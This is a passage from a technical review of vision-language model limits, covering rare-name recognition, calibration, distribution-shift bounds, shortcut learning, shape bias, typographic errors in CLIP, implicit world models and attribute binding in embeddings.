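*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar effect in much stronger models. Its 3,500 questions ask for the exact name of something in a picture, such as a bird, a temple, a logo or a telephone. "Dog" is wrong if the picture shows a Bichon Frise. The researchers excluded images with text that gave the answer away and replaced near-duplicates of images in two large public web collections.

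The training data of models such as Gemini is private, so one paper could not count the examples in it. It instead used the frequency rank of each name in the vocabulary of MetaCLIP, a public method for assembling CLIP-style training data. The names most models got right were mostly common, and the harder questions involved rarer names. This agrees with the earlier frequency results, but the paper shows the pattern as overlapping curves and gives no slope, so it can't confirm that each equal gain in performance requires ten times as many examples.

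In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led with 47.4%, ahead of Kimi K2.5 with 46.3%, Claude Opus 4.5 with 36.8% and GPT-5.2 with 28.0%. These scores are low partly by design, because Zhou and colleagues first ran the candidate questions through five strong models, discarded those that all five answered correctly and removed some of the other easy ones. The researchers work at Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K2.5.

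The results by category are more mixed. Gemini 3 Pro scored 59.4 on sports and 45.1 on nature, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the abundance of sports and brands on the web. But Seed-1.5-vision-pro, a ByteDance model, did better on nature (41.4) than on brands (32.3). If frequency explains these differences, it must be frequency in each company's own data, which can differ a good deal from the web.

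A user could work around rare names if the models knew when they were guessing. Zhou and colleagues asked five models to give their best guess and a confidence between 0 and 100%. They then sorted the answers into groups of similar confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. It is the average gap between how often a model was right and how confident it was. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero. Kimi K2.5 did best, with a gap of 37.9 points, and Qwen3-VL-235B did worst, with 69.0 in its standard version. Gemini 3 Pro gave at least 95% confidence for more than 85% of its answers, although it got fewer than half of the questions right in the main test.

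Confidence was somewhat useful for predicting accuracy. For Kimi K2.5, answers with 10 points more confidence were about 5.5 points more accurate. Of the five models, only GPT-5.1 made much use of low confidence, and it declined to answer 16.3% of the questions in the main test. Still, none of the five gave a reliable warning when a picture was outside what the model had learned.

A model can also fail to use knowledge it has because it misidentifies what is in a picture. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models on questions about people, places and objects that were pictured but not named. On average, 76.3% of the wrong answers came from mistaking the subject for something else. When the subject's name replaced the picture, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly. The language model had the facts, but the system had failed to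 link the picture to the name. Training on plenty of text about a building evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can recognise it.

For some pictures, models had even learned the link but did not always retrieve it. Min and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly on only some attempts and added a sentence to its written reasoning. A sentence giving a distinctive detail, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting, raised accuracy by 13.3 points, while a general description of the picture raised it by only 2.1. The team then trained two small models to look for such details, but their WorldVQA scores rose only from 17.5% to 19.0% and from 20.5% to 22.3%. Better use of existing knowledge therefore helps a little, but these models probably lack the knowledge needed for most of the rare names in that test.

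### A limit on the loss

All these results come from particular collections of images. Oh and colleagues, whose experiments with LLaVA models found the largest losses when images and text shifted together, also derived a general limit on how much a shift can cost. It uses mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

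If a model gives the same answer to everything, its answers carry no information about the inputs, so the mutual information is zero. A high value means that the answers depend closely on the images and questions. But some datasets have more varied answers than others, so Oh and colleagues subtract the mutual information between the inputs and the correct answers, and call the result effective mutual information. Like the trend line in effective robustness, the subtraction is meant to avoid confusing a harder test with a worse model.

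In its simpler form, the limit is

loss of effective mutual information ≤ H · (√D_image + √D_text) + r

D_image and D_text are Jensen–Shannon divergences that measure how far the new images and the new text differ from the familiar ones. In bits, each ranges from zero for identical distributions to one for distributions that don't overlap. H depends on how uncertain the answers are, and r depends on how far the model's answers differ overall from the correct ones. If D_image is 0.04 and D_text is 0.09, an image shift alone contributes 0.2 H, a text shift alone contributes 0.3 H, and both together contribute 0.5 H. A fuller version of the formula adds terms for changes in how images and questions are paired and in the rule that links them to answers.

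Oh and colleagues checked the theory by estimating both sides of the inequality for the 61 shifts in their experiments. The estimated limit and the estimated loss rose and fell together, so the limit is useful for ranking shifts by risk before anyone has labelled the new data. It can't be used to predict how much accuracy a model will lose, because an upper limit is also consistent with a small loss or none.

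The limit can be very loose when a shift only changes how common something is. Suppose that 5% of a model's training images are sketches and 95% are photographs, and a user then sends it only sketches. The divergence is about 0.86 out of a possible 1, so this counts as a very large shift. But if the model was trained on 400 million images, 20 million of them were sketches, and it may handle sketches well. Whether the training data cover a case matters more here than how common the case was.

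### Natural variation and combined inputs

The same issue affects tests of newer models. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models on photographs that classifiers had failed on, objects with misleading labels stuck to them, and generated pictures of animals in odd situations. SigLIP2, a newer relative of CLIP, generally held up best. CLIP did worst on the generated animals, with 38.25%. An automatic search had written and revised the descriptions used to generate those pictures to make a classifier fail, so the figure is closer to a worst case.

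The study's most useful comparison is between standard CLIP and versions given extra training to resist tiny, deliberate changes to pixels. On some of the tests these versions did worse than standard CLIP, scoring 34.17% on the photographs and 31.6% on the mislabelled objects. Taori and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2020, when protection against artificial changes rarely helped with natural ones. Jia and colleagues suggest that more varied training data may explain SigLIP2's lead. This is reasonable, but SigLIP2 also uses a different training formula, and they didn't vary the data and the formula separately as Fang and colleagues did.

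Adding other kinds of input might get around the problem, since a barking dog sounds much the same however it is drawn. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea with 7,402 trained networks. In one task, a network learns to recognise seven actions, such as eating and running, from video and sound. It trains on two of three groups (people, animals and cartoon characters) and is tested on the remaining group. Another task uses video and sound from different kitchens, and a third uses vibration and sound to diagnose faults in motors running at different speeds. The study compares plain training, which pools the available data, with eight methods designed to cope with shifts.

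| Task | Plain training, one source (%) | Plain training, several sources (%) | Best special method, several sources (%) | Trained on the target itself (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions | 51.25 | 59.78 | 64.87 | 71.05 |
| People, animals and cartoons | 61.54 | 68.93 | 70.95 | 92.81 |
| Motor faults | 42.63 | 69.90 | 78.23 | 99.87 |

In all three tasks, adding data sources improved performance more than the best special method did. On people, animals and cartoons, the special method's two-point lead is hardly larger than the variation between repeated runs. Dong and colleagues therefore advise collecting data from another source before trying a cleverer method. The advice is sound, but the table slightly overstates the support for it. Extra sources also bring more examples, so variety alone may not explain the gain, and the motor networks gained two sources rather than one.

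Sound was a weak backup for the picture. Removing it from the videos of people, animals and cartoons lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 3.2 points, while removing the picture lowered it by 36.5 to 43.9. A stronger audio encoder made almost no difference, so the soundtracks probably carry less information about the action. With plain training, hiding one input at random during training raised accuracy on sound alone from 28.54% to 32.68%, with almost no loss of accuracy when both inputs were available. That is worth doing if a camera might fail, though accuracy on sound alone remains low.

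An extra input can make a model less accurate. When Dong and colleagues trained networks to judge sentiment from English-language videos and tested them on Chinese ones, removing the text left accuracy the same or improved it for every method. The networks had learned to rely on English words, which didn't help them interpret Chinese text, while what they had learned from faces and voices carried over better.

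CLIP is the clearest example of how coverage affects performance. With no training on either task, it recognised 91.08% of the actions by people, animals and cartoon characters, almost as many as a network trained on the target group and about 20 points more than the best special method. On the kitchen videos, filmed from the cook's point of view, it recognised only 32.95%, barely half the score of the best special method. Cartoons are common on the web, while close-up footage of someone's own hands rinsing a pan is presumably much rarer. The kitchen actions are also harder to tell apart, and CLIP works from still images, so coverage may not explain the whole difference.

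## Features that suffice in training and fail on new questions

A model may not learn everything its training data could teach, even when the data has good coverage. Training changes a model only in ways that lower the loss, and a model can often get the loss very low by using one feature of an image and ignoring the rest. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes many cases in which that feature was a shortcut, meaning that it predicted the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. A network that recognises cows in pastures may miss a cow on a beach because it learned to rely on grass. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays partly from a metal marker that showed which hospital had taken the scan.

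A feature can also be reliable but too narrow. The label "mug" correctly answers "What is this?" for a mug in any kitchen, but it does not help answer "How many are there?" An image encoder that records only the kind of object is not using a shortcut in the strict sense, but it will still fail when a question asks about something else.

### Why an easy feature can crowd out a harder one

Consider a CLIP-style model and a batch of just four pictures, with the captions "two mugs", "three spoons", "one dog" and "five candles". Two features could identify the right caption: the kind of object and the number of objects. Suppose the encoders learn to recognise kinds of object first. For picture i, let pᵢ be the probability that the model gives to the right caption. The contrastive loss for that picture is −log pᵢ, and its slope with respect to the similarity of the matching pair is

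∂L / ∂sᵢᵢ = −(1 − pᵢ) / τ

The slopes for the wrong captions add up to the same amount with the opposite sign. The size of the whole correction therefore depends on 1 − pᵢ, the probability still going to wrong captions. For the picture of two mugs, the numbers might look like this:

| Other captions in the batch | What the encoders record | Probability of the right caption | Loss | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
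| Spoons, dog, candles | Nothing yet | 25% | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| Spoons, dog, candles | Kind of object | 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Three mugs, dog, candles | Kind of object | 50% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Three mugs, dog, candles | Kind and number | 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Once the encoders learn the kind of object, the correction is 75 times smaller, although they still can't count. Because the correction isn't zero, very long training might eventually teach them to. But the model can reduce the remaining loss more easily by lowering τ, which exaggerates the differences in similarity it already produces without teaching it anything new about the pictures.

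A second mug caption in the batch restores the pressure to count, as the third row shows. CLIP's batches of 32,768 pairs would often have contained several mugs. But real captions also mention colours, brands and rooms, so a model can usually tell "blue mug on my desk" from "Grandma's tea set" without counting. If neither caption gives a number, counting doesn't help. Katherine Storrs, quoted in the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), attributes vision-language models' failures on simple visual tests to a similar gap in their training data, which name plenty of objects but include few captions that precisely describe the size, shape and position of lines. Some people with brain injuries can also recognise real objects but struggle to identify geometric shapes or separate two overlapping ones, though Storrs calls this pattern extremely rare.

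Feature suppression is a model's neglect of a usable feature. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, studied it in models trained on images without captions. Such a model is given two altered copies of each photograph and has to find each copy's partner among copies of other photographs. The kind of object would identify the partner, but so would the mix of colours, which is easier to compute. The researchers built datasets in which they could control how two features competed. In one, they attached the same random string of bits to both copies of an image, so that the bits could help identify the partner even though they were unrelated to the picture.

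A few such bits were enough to suppress the other features, and sometimes to prevent the network from learning them at all. So few are needed because twenty bits can form about a million different strings. In a batch the size of CLIP's, a given image would have a unique string about 97% of the time, so a network could solve the task almost perfectly using only the bits, without recognising any objects.

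The usual protection is to crop the copies differently and alter their colours, so that the mix of colours no longer identifies the partner. Chen, Luo and Li found that existing methods depended critically on such alterations, but these can't remove every easy feature. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024), a paper on reducing feature suppression, cites earlier findings that some of them also destroy the information a network would need to learn a feature. For example, a network trained on randomly recoloured fruit is likely to ignore colour, even though colour helps identify ripe tomatoes.

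Robinson and colleagues (2021) showed in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that better optimisation of the contrastive loss does not solve the problem in general. In the table's batch of mugs, spoons, dog and candles, for example, an encoder that records only the kind of object can reach the same loss as one that also records the number, so minimising the loss does not favour the second. They also found that the choice of pairs affects which features a network learns. Harder pairs improved some features but weakened others that the network had previously represented well.

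They therefore proposed a training method that subtracts a small amount ε from the similarity of the right pair and adds ε to the similarities of the wrong ones, as if the features the network relies on had become less useful. If ε is large enough to divide the odds of the right caption by 55, the 99% in the example falls to 64%, and the correction rises from 0.01 to 0.36. The network can respond by strengthening the old feature, so the method doesn't force it to learn a new one. In the experiments, the method still reduced suppression, and results improved on ordinary and medical images.

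*Learning the Unlearned* extends the work to training with images and text. Its method trains in stages. After each stage, it groups the examples by what the model has already learned, and in the next stage it compares each example only with others in the same group. A mug is then compared only with other mugs, as in the third row of the table, so recognising the kind of object is no longer enough to tell the examples apart. An older alternative is to make the network reconstruct the image as well, which penalises it for discarding detail, but the paper rules this out for models on the scale of CLIP because it takes too much computation.

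### Texture in place of shape

An elephant's skin identifies the animal about as well as its outline does, at least in ordinary photographs, and a network can recognise skin from a small patch. To find out which feature networks use, Geirhos and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images in which the two disagree, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They counted how often people and networks named the shape and how often the texture, and calculated

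shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used network trained on ImageNet, had 22.1%, and VGG-16 had 17.2%. AlexNet, the oldest and least accurate of the four networks tested, had the highest of the networks at 42.9%, so greater accuracy didn't come with a more human-like shape bias.

The networks also did much worse than people on black silhouettes and outline drawings, but their training had included no such images. A low score could mean that a network ignores shape, or only that flat black areas are unfamiliar. The conflicting images avoid this problem. When the same researchers trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of many different paintings, which made texture useless for predicting the label, its shape bias rose to about 81%. The network was therefore able to use shape, but ordinary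 training had not required it.

Newer networks rely less on texture but still do badly on shape. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) tested five strong networks on computer-generated objects with misleading textures and no shading. On average, the networks classified 35% by shape and 27% by texture, a shape bias of about 56% (the share of shape answers among those matching either shape or texture). People asked to name the shape got 87% right. The people were told which feature to use and the networks were not, but that can't account for the whole gap, because the networks' shape and texture answers together amount to only about 61%.

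In a study published in the journal iScience in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and their team at New York University compared people with a much larger collection of networks, more than 200 in all. According to dpa-AFX's German news-agency report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, the networks varied widely in design and training, and included conventional image-recognition networks and networks trained on images together with text. The researchers altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some versions were plain black silhouettes, some showed only a texture such as fur, and others filled the frame with many small copies of objects, which kept the details but destroyed the outline.

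None of the networks reproduced the human pattern across all conditions. When only the silhouette could identify the object, they consistently did worse than people. The networks trained with text were generally more human-like, but they lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or shown alone. This fits the earlier findings on CLIP, whose robustness on unfamiliar styles came largely from training on web images in those styles. Captions and varied pictures had made these networks better at recognising objects, but the networks still didn't use the outline as people do.

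In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named them easily, but most of the networks failed. *Studie* (2026), a report from the German public radio station Deutschlandfunk, lists "crossword puzzle", "window screen" and "chain mail" among their answers for cats and butterflies. These are all ImageNet categories, so at least some of the networks were probably choosing from that dataset's fixed list of labels. An area full of small crosses does look something like chain mail, and nobody had instructed the networks to name the outline instead of the filling. The experiment is strong evidence that the filling dominates in most of these networks when it competes with the outline, but weaker evidence that they contain no information about the outline. Neither news report names a chat model such as GPT-6 Astra among those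 tested.

Correct answers on silhouettes can be misleading too. Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, rearranged animal silhouettes, keeping the local curves but changing how the parts fitted together. This made the animals harder for people to recognise but had little effect on the networks. A network can evidently identify a bear's silhouette from the curve of an ear or a paw, wherever it appears, so someone who tested the network only on intact silhouettes would wrongly conclude that it had learned the bear's overall shape.

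Researchers disagree about whether more data can fix this. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that it can't for purely feed-forward convolutional networks, which pass small local patches through successive layers without feedback. He traces the bias to the design itself and calls for architectures that combine information from the whole image. On the other side, *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) gives evidence that networks can learn to join separate pieces of an outline. Its researchers showed objects as short line segments that followed the outline, and as dots that gave no direction. A network that joins the pieces should benefit from the direction, so they measured

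integration bias = accuracy with segments − accuracy with dots

Networks trained on more data had a larger integration bias, and those with a larger bias were more accurate and more robust. When the researchers trained networks specifically on this task, the networks acquired a stronger shape bias than networks trained directly for shape. This is evidence against the idea that data cannot help, though it doesn't refute Kayyam's narrower claim. A network can prefer shape over texture on conflicting images and still be insensitive to how the parts fit together, as Baker and Elder found. The contour result is the more useful of the two for choosing training data, because it identifies a specific skill to train and a way to measure it.

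### Written labels that override the object

Text or symbols added to an image can override an object's appearance in CLIP's classifications. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) photographed a Granny Smith apple, which CLIP identified with 85.6% probability. When they stuck a piece of paper reading "iPod" on the apple, CLIP gave 99.7% to "iPod" and 0.1% to "Granny Smith". Drawing dollar signs over a picture could similarly make the model answer "piggy bank".

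The error makes sense given what CLIP had to learn. On the web, writing in a picture often matches the caption. A photograph of a packet marked "flour", for example, probably has "flour" in its caption. Reading the text is therefore an excellent way to pick the right caption, and the task doesn't require a model to distinguish a word printed on an object from the object itself. Relying on the text became a problem only when someone put the wrong word on an apple.

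The apple had almost disappeared from the model's answer, but the model could still represent such objects. In *Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) learned projections of CLIP's embeddings, which keep some directions in the vector and discard others. One projection kept mainly information about text in the image, and another removed much of it. Misleading labels caused fewer errors with the second projection, so a label doesn't necessarily erase the object from the embedding. The mug example needs a different repair because the encoders never learned the number. Removing a misleading feature can expose a useful one only if the model has learned the useful one.

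The weakness carried over to vision-language models that used CLIP's encoder. In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found it in both commercial and open models. They used what they learned about its causes, including that more informative prompts help, to reduce the loss of accuracy from 42.07% to 13.90%. A prompt can't add to what the encoder recorded, so some of the errors must have come from how the language model used that information. Training CLIP to resist tiny pixel changes doesn't solve the problem, since the versions trained this way that Jia and colleagues tested still did badly on mislabelled objects.

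The right fix depends on the task, because users sometimes need the system to read text in an image. A pharmacist's assistant should read the label on a bottle of white tablets, since the tablets may all look alike. An encoder that ignored writing would be safer with the apple but no help with the bottle. Ideally the system would represent both the writing and the object's appearance, and use the question to choose between them.

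### Accurate predictions without a coherent map

It is hard to say exactly what a complete representation of a photograph would contain, so a test of whether a model has one is always open to dispute. Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, and his colleagues avoided this problem by studying sequence models, which predict the next item in a list and take no images as input. They chose subjects whose true structure is known, such as street maps, which determine the possible turns, and planetary motion, which follows Newton's laws.

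For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained models on directions for journeys around Manhattan. Each sequence listed the start, the destination and then the turns, without any map. The models gave accurate directions 99% of the time, as the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* reports. But when the researchers tried to reconstruct a map from a model's output, they got roads that don't exist, leaps across Central Park and diagonal routes through the city's rectangular grid. According to Vafa, turning right and turning left implied completely different maps of Manhattan.

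The researchers also had an exact criterion for a coherent map. Suppose two drivers with the same destination arrive at the same corner by different routes, s and s′. Whatever happened on the way, the same turns are now open to both, so

valid continuations after s = valid continuations after s′

A model that tracks the driver's position should treat the two histories alike. The trained models often didn't, even though nearly every turn they proposed was legal. A test that checks one turn at a time can't detect this, because most corners have several legal turns, and a model can pick one of them after each history even if it places the driver somewhere different each time.

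The fault became clear when the researchers added detours, occasionally replacing the model's chosen turn with another legal one, as a closed street might. With detours at about 1% of turns, a model trained on shortest routes gave valid directions only about two thirds of the time. On a route of 40 turns, the probability of at least one detour is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%, so we would expect roughly this result if the model coped with undisturbed journeys but hardly ever recovered from a detour.

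Shortest routes rarely include wrong turns, so a model can predict them well without learning how to recover from one. The researchers also trained a model on random walks through Manhattan's streets, and it handled detours far better. Random walks reach the same corner from many directions and leave it by many others, so training on them made it more useful for the model to track its location. As with the mugs, what the model learned depended on which distinctions the training required.

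### Good orbits, wrong forces

In the second set of experiments, the researchers asked the model a new question. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a sequence model on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. The researchers then fine-tuned the model, meaning that they trained it a little further, to output the force on a planet instead of its next position. The correct force follows Newton's law of gravitation,

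F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The fine-tuned model predicted the forces poorly. A search for a short formula that matched its output found complicated expressions that looked nothing like Newton's law, and repeating the search on different samples of solar systems gave different formulas. The model behaved as though each sample had its own law of gravity, so it had apparently not learned a single law, even a slightly wrong one.

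That a model could predict the orbits so well without a law of force is less strange than it sounds. Planets follow smooth, regular curves, and several earlier positions reveal most of what is needed to continue one. Astronomers predicted planetary positions usefully for centuries before Newton. Still, the question about forces is closely related to the one about positions. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are a planet's positions at equal intervals of length Δt, its acceleration is approximately

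(x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃) / Δt²

so someone with accurate predictions could estimate the acceleration with a pencil. The fine-tuned model needed to make some connection of this kind, and its original training had given it little reason to prepare for one.

Critics can object that fine-tuning is an unreliable way to find out what a model has learned. A small set of new examples fits many different rules, and which one the model settles on depends on the learning rate, the amount of data and which layers can change. The model might contain the right structure in a form that fine-tuning doesn't reach. Research on the board game Othello supports this possibility. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a model only on lists of moves, then recovered the positions of the pieces from its internal activations. When they edited those activations to represent a different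 board, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. On this view, a poor result after fine-tuning would show only that one method of extraction failed.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues have a partial answer. Besides the force experiment, they adapted models to many small artificial tasks whose answers depended only on the true state of the system, such as the arrangement of an Othello board. After each adaptation, they checked how the model extended the task to new inputs. A model that organises its knowledge by state should give the same answer for two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and should distinguish between different boards. Averaging over many tasks makes it less likely that one awkward dataset or unlucky fit explains the result.

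In Othello, the models tended to group boards by which moves were legal next, so they could treat two boards with different pieces much the same if both allowed the same moves. This grouping is sufficient for predicting legal moves, which is what the training required, but it fails on questions such as which player has more pieces, because boards with the same legal moves can have different scores.

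The reply shows that the missing information has little influence on what the model learns next from a small dataset. It doesn't prove that the model lacks this information, and the Othello activations are good evidence that some of it is there. Whether the information is absent or only unused matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to know what a network contains, but less to a hospital that adapts a general image model with a few hundred labelled scans, because an unused feature won't improve its diagnoses. More labelled scans or a different way of adapting the model might get it to use the feature, but the hospital would have to try both to find out. Vafa's models were small and learned from a single kind of data, so their particular errors are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026. But the experiments show that, for a model of any size, near-perfect predictions in training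 don't establish that its representation will suit the next question.

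## What a single image embedding cannot represent

It is easier to tell missing information from unused information in a CLIP-style model, because the model compares just one image embedding i with one text embedding t. Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine similarity is the dot product,

score = i · t = i₁t₁ + i₂t₂ + … + i_N t_N

where N is the number of coordinates, 512 in a common version of CLIP. Every task has to become a comparison of such scores.

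### A red cube and a blue sphere

Suppose an image embedding simply adds up one vector for each thing in the picture. One picture shows a red cube and a blue sphere, and another shows a blue cube and a red sphere. Their embeddings are then identical:

red + cube + blue + sphere = blue + cube + red + sphere

The embedding contains the colours and shapes in a picture but not which colour belongs to which shape, a link that researchers call attribute binding. Two pictures that differ only in this pairing therefore get the same score with any caption, however precise. A representation that keeps the contents but loses their arrangement is known as a bag of words.

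CLIP behaves much like this when it matches images with captions. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, gave it computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, each with the correct caption and a copy of that caption with the colours swapped. CLIP chose the correct caption 56% of the time. On two sets of animal pictures, it was correct 51% and 50% of the time, no better than chance.

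But the parts can be combined in other ways. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding is +1 for cube and red, and −1 for sphere and blue.

| How the coordinate combines the parts | Red cube, blue sphere | Blue cube, red sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Add everything | 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Multiply each colour by its shape, then add | (1)(1) + (−1)(−1) = 2 | (−1)(1) + (1)(−1) = −2 |

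Multiplying first distinguishes the two scenes. This coordinate alone can't distinguish a red cube from a blue sphere, since both products are 1, but other coordinates with different patterns of signs can. A single vector can therefore represent binding, at least for small scenes. The difference gets smaller with more objects, because swapping two colours in a scene with k objects changes only two of the k terms. In an idealised code of this kind, the cosine similarity between a scene and its swapped version is 1 − 2/k, which is 0 for two objects, 0.8 for ten and 0.96 for fifty.

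### Four conditions for an ideal embedding

*Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song et al., 2025) argues that the problem is geometric and that training cannot remove it. The paper assumes perfect encoders that can place each image and caption anywhere on the unit sphere, and examines whether any placement meets four conditions.

| Condition | What the embeddings must do |
|---|---|
| Content | Score a picture higher with objects it shows than with absent ones, and keep a red cube closer to a blue cube than to a dog |
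| Attribute binding | Place a red cube with a blue sphere somewhere other than a blue cube with a red sphere |
| Spatial relations | Change when an object moves, and bring together pictures with the same arrangement |
| Negation | Give a picture of a chair a low score with "not a chair", and place "not a chair" closer to "not a penguin" than "chair" is to "penguin" |

According to the abstract, no embedding space can meet any two of these conditions at once, but the proofs cover only the three pairs that include the content condition.

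The binding proof has two steps. Kang and colleagues first look for the best embedding v of a picture that shows a cube and a sphere. They choose the unit vector that maximises

v · cube + v · sphere − Σ v · (every other object)

If the vectors for all objects roughly cancel when added together, as they would if they pointed in random directions, the maximum lies in the direction of cube + sphere. In the second step, colour shifts an object's embedding slightly towards the word for that colour:

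red cube = (1 − δ) · cube + p · "red"

Here δ is small and p sets the size of the shift. For objects that are no more typically red than blue, such as a cube and a sphere, p is the same. Adding the coloured objects together then gives, apart from a scaling factor,

(1 − δ) · (cube + sphere) + p · "red" + q · "blue"

where q is the corresponding shift for blue. Exchanging the colours leaves this expression unchanged, so the binding is lost.

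### What the proof assumes

The first step of the proof requires the embedding to maximize a particular sum, but the content condition requires only that objects in the image score higher than absent ones. If an image contains a cube but no dog, an embedding that scores 0.5 with "cube" and 0.1 with "dog" satisfies the condition and can still encode other information.

The second step assumes that red shifts every object's embedding in the same direction. Kang and colleagues call this a strong assumption and test it by adding random noise. The embeddings of the two scenes remain almost parallel. But their binding condition only requires the embeddings to differ, so almost parallel ones technically satisfy it. A trained encoder could also add something more useful than noise, such as a component that appears only when a cube is red.

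*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) makes the general objection precise. It restates the conditions for content and binding and shows that some placement of unit vectors satisfies both, with a positive gap between the right caption and every wrong one. Any proof of impossibility therefore needs an extra assumption. The restated conditions leave out location, negation and the requirement that a red cube stay close to a blue one, so the result doesn't answer every point made by Kang and colleagues. The last requirement is easy to add, however, by giving most of the embedding's length to the objects and a little to the colours and the colour-shape products.

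The negation proof has a similar gap. Maximising makes the embedding of "not a chair" the exact opposite of "chair", and since (−a) · (−b) = a · b, "not a chair" and "not a penguin" are as far apart as "chair" and "penguin". That is wrong, because almost every picture fits both negated captions. But if all negated captions also shared a component that other captions lack, they would be close together and still score low with the objects they exclude.

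For spatial relations, Kang and colleagues use three pictures. The first has the same object locations as the second and the same relationship between objects as the third, so its embedding should be similar to both of theirs. Let a, b and c be perpendicular unit vectors for the captions that fit the first picture, where a and b describe locations and c describes the relationship. In the proof, the pictures' embeddings have the spatial components a + b + c, a + b − c and −a − b + c. The first has a dot product of 1 with the second but −1 with the third. The minus signs come from pushing each embedding away from captions that don't fit the picture. If those captions contributed nothing instead, the components would be a + b + c, a + b and c, and both dot products would be positive.

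Kang and colleagues have therefore shown that embeddings that combine their parts by simple addition must fail. The result is useful because this is a natural arrangement for a model that learns from captions, but it is weaker than the claim that no ideal CLIP can exist.

### Binding that CLIP records but does not match

If CLIP's embeddings of the two scenes were identical, no later processing could tell the scenes apart. To check whether the embeddings distinguish such scenes, Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property such as the cube's colour from an embedding. They tested the probes on combinations of colour and shape absent from the probes' training data. The probes were right 96% of the time from image embeddings and 100% from text embeddings, compared with 12% for guessing among eight colours.

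Probes can overstate what a model represents, so the researchers also trained encoders to recognise which attributes were present without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders still reached 66% for images and 85% for text, so a high score on text is weak evidence of binding. The 30-point difference for images is much stronger evidence, and a search task supports it. Given pictures of green spheres and red cubes, a linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings could tell whether a single red sphere was among them, with more than 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects. Because the other objects already included red ones and spheres, the classifier had to detect the combination.

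CLIP's image embeddings therefore contain much of the binding, as do its text embeddings, but the two record it along different directions. The dot product doesn't line them up. Koishigarina and colleagues corrected this with one learned matrix A, which rotates and stretches the text embedding before the comparison:

score = i · (A t)

Training A with swapped captions as wrong answers, while leaving both encoders unchanged, raised accuracy on new pictures of coloured shapes from 58% to 95%. The resulting model was slightly worse at naming single objects.

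Kang and colleagues were wrong, at least for colours and shapes, to argue that retraining or reprojecting CLIP's embeddings could not fix them. Their evidence is about spatial relations, where a fine-tuned CLIP and a small network that scored pairs of embeddings both stayed close to chance. They trained both on a modest set of synthetic images, so the failure could be due to the training as much as the embeddings.

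Ordinary training gives a model very little reason to line up the two kinds of embedding. A wrong caption drawn at random almost never contains the same words as the right one in a different arrangement, so the feature suppression that affects counting affects binding too. Lo puts a limit on what a model can gain. For a simple contrastive loss with one wrong caption per image, learning to bind lowers the loss by at most

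π · log 2 + a very small term

where π is the probability that the wrong caption has the same words as the right one. If that happens once in 10,000 captions, the gain is about 0.00007. A model that got every binding exactly backwards would pay hardly any more than one that ignored binding.

### Keeping a map of similarities

Kang and colleagues propose a repair that avoids relying on a single image vector. They keep CLIP's vectors for image patches and word pieces, and calculate the cosine similarity between every patch and every word piece. With 30 text positions, 196 patches and one vector for the whole image, this gives a table of 30 × 197 = 5,910 similarities instead of one. A small network with two convolutional layers then computes a score from patterns in the table.

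In the table, the rows for "red" and "cube" can have their high and low values at the same patches, and the order of the columns preserves the layout of the picture. Words such as "left of" don't correspond to any patch, so Kang and colleagues overwrite the rows for these words with fixed random values that the network learns to recognise. The network never receives the image or the text itself.

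| Test | Chance (%) | CLIP (%) | Similarity map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding, coloured shapes | 25 | 20.2 | 39.9 |
| Binding, recoloured objects | 50 | 63.1 | 95.7 |
| Binding, photographs | 50 | 61.8 | 68.1 |
| Spatial relations, staged photographs | 25 | 30.5 | 63.7 |
| Spatial relations, COCO photographs | 50 | 48.9 | 72.4 |
| Negation, COCO photographs | 25 | 41.5 | 48.6 |

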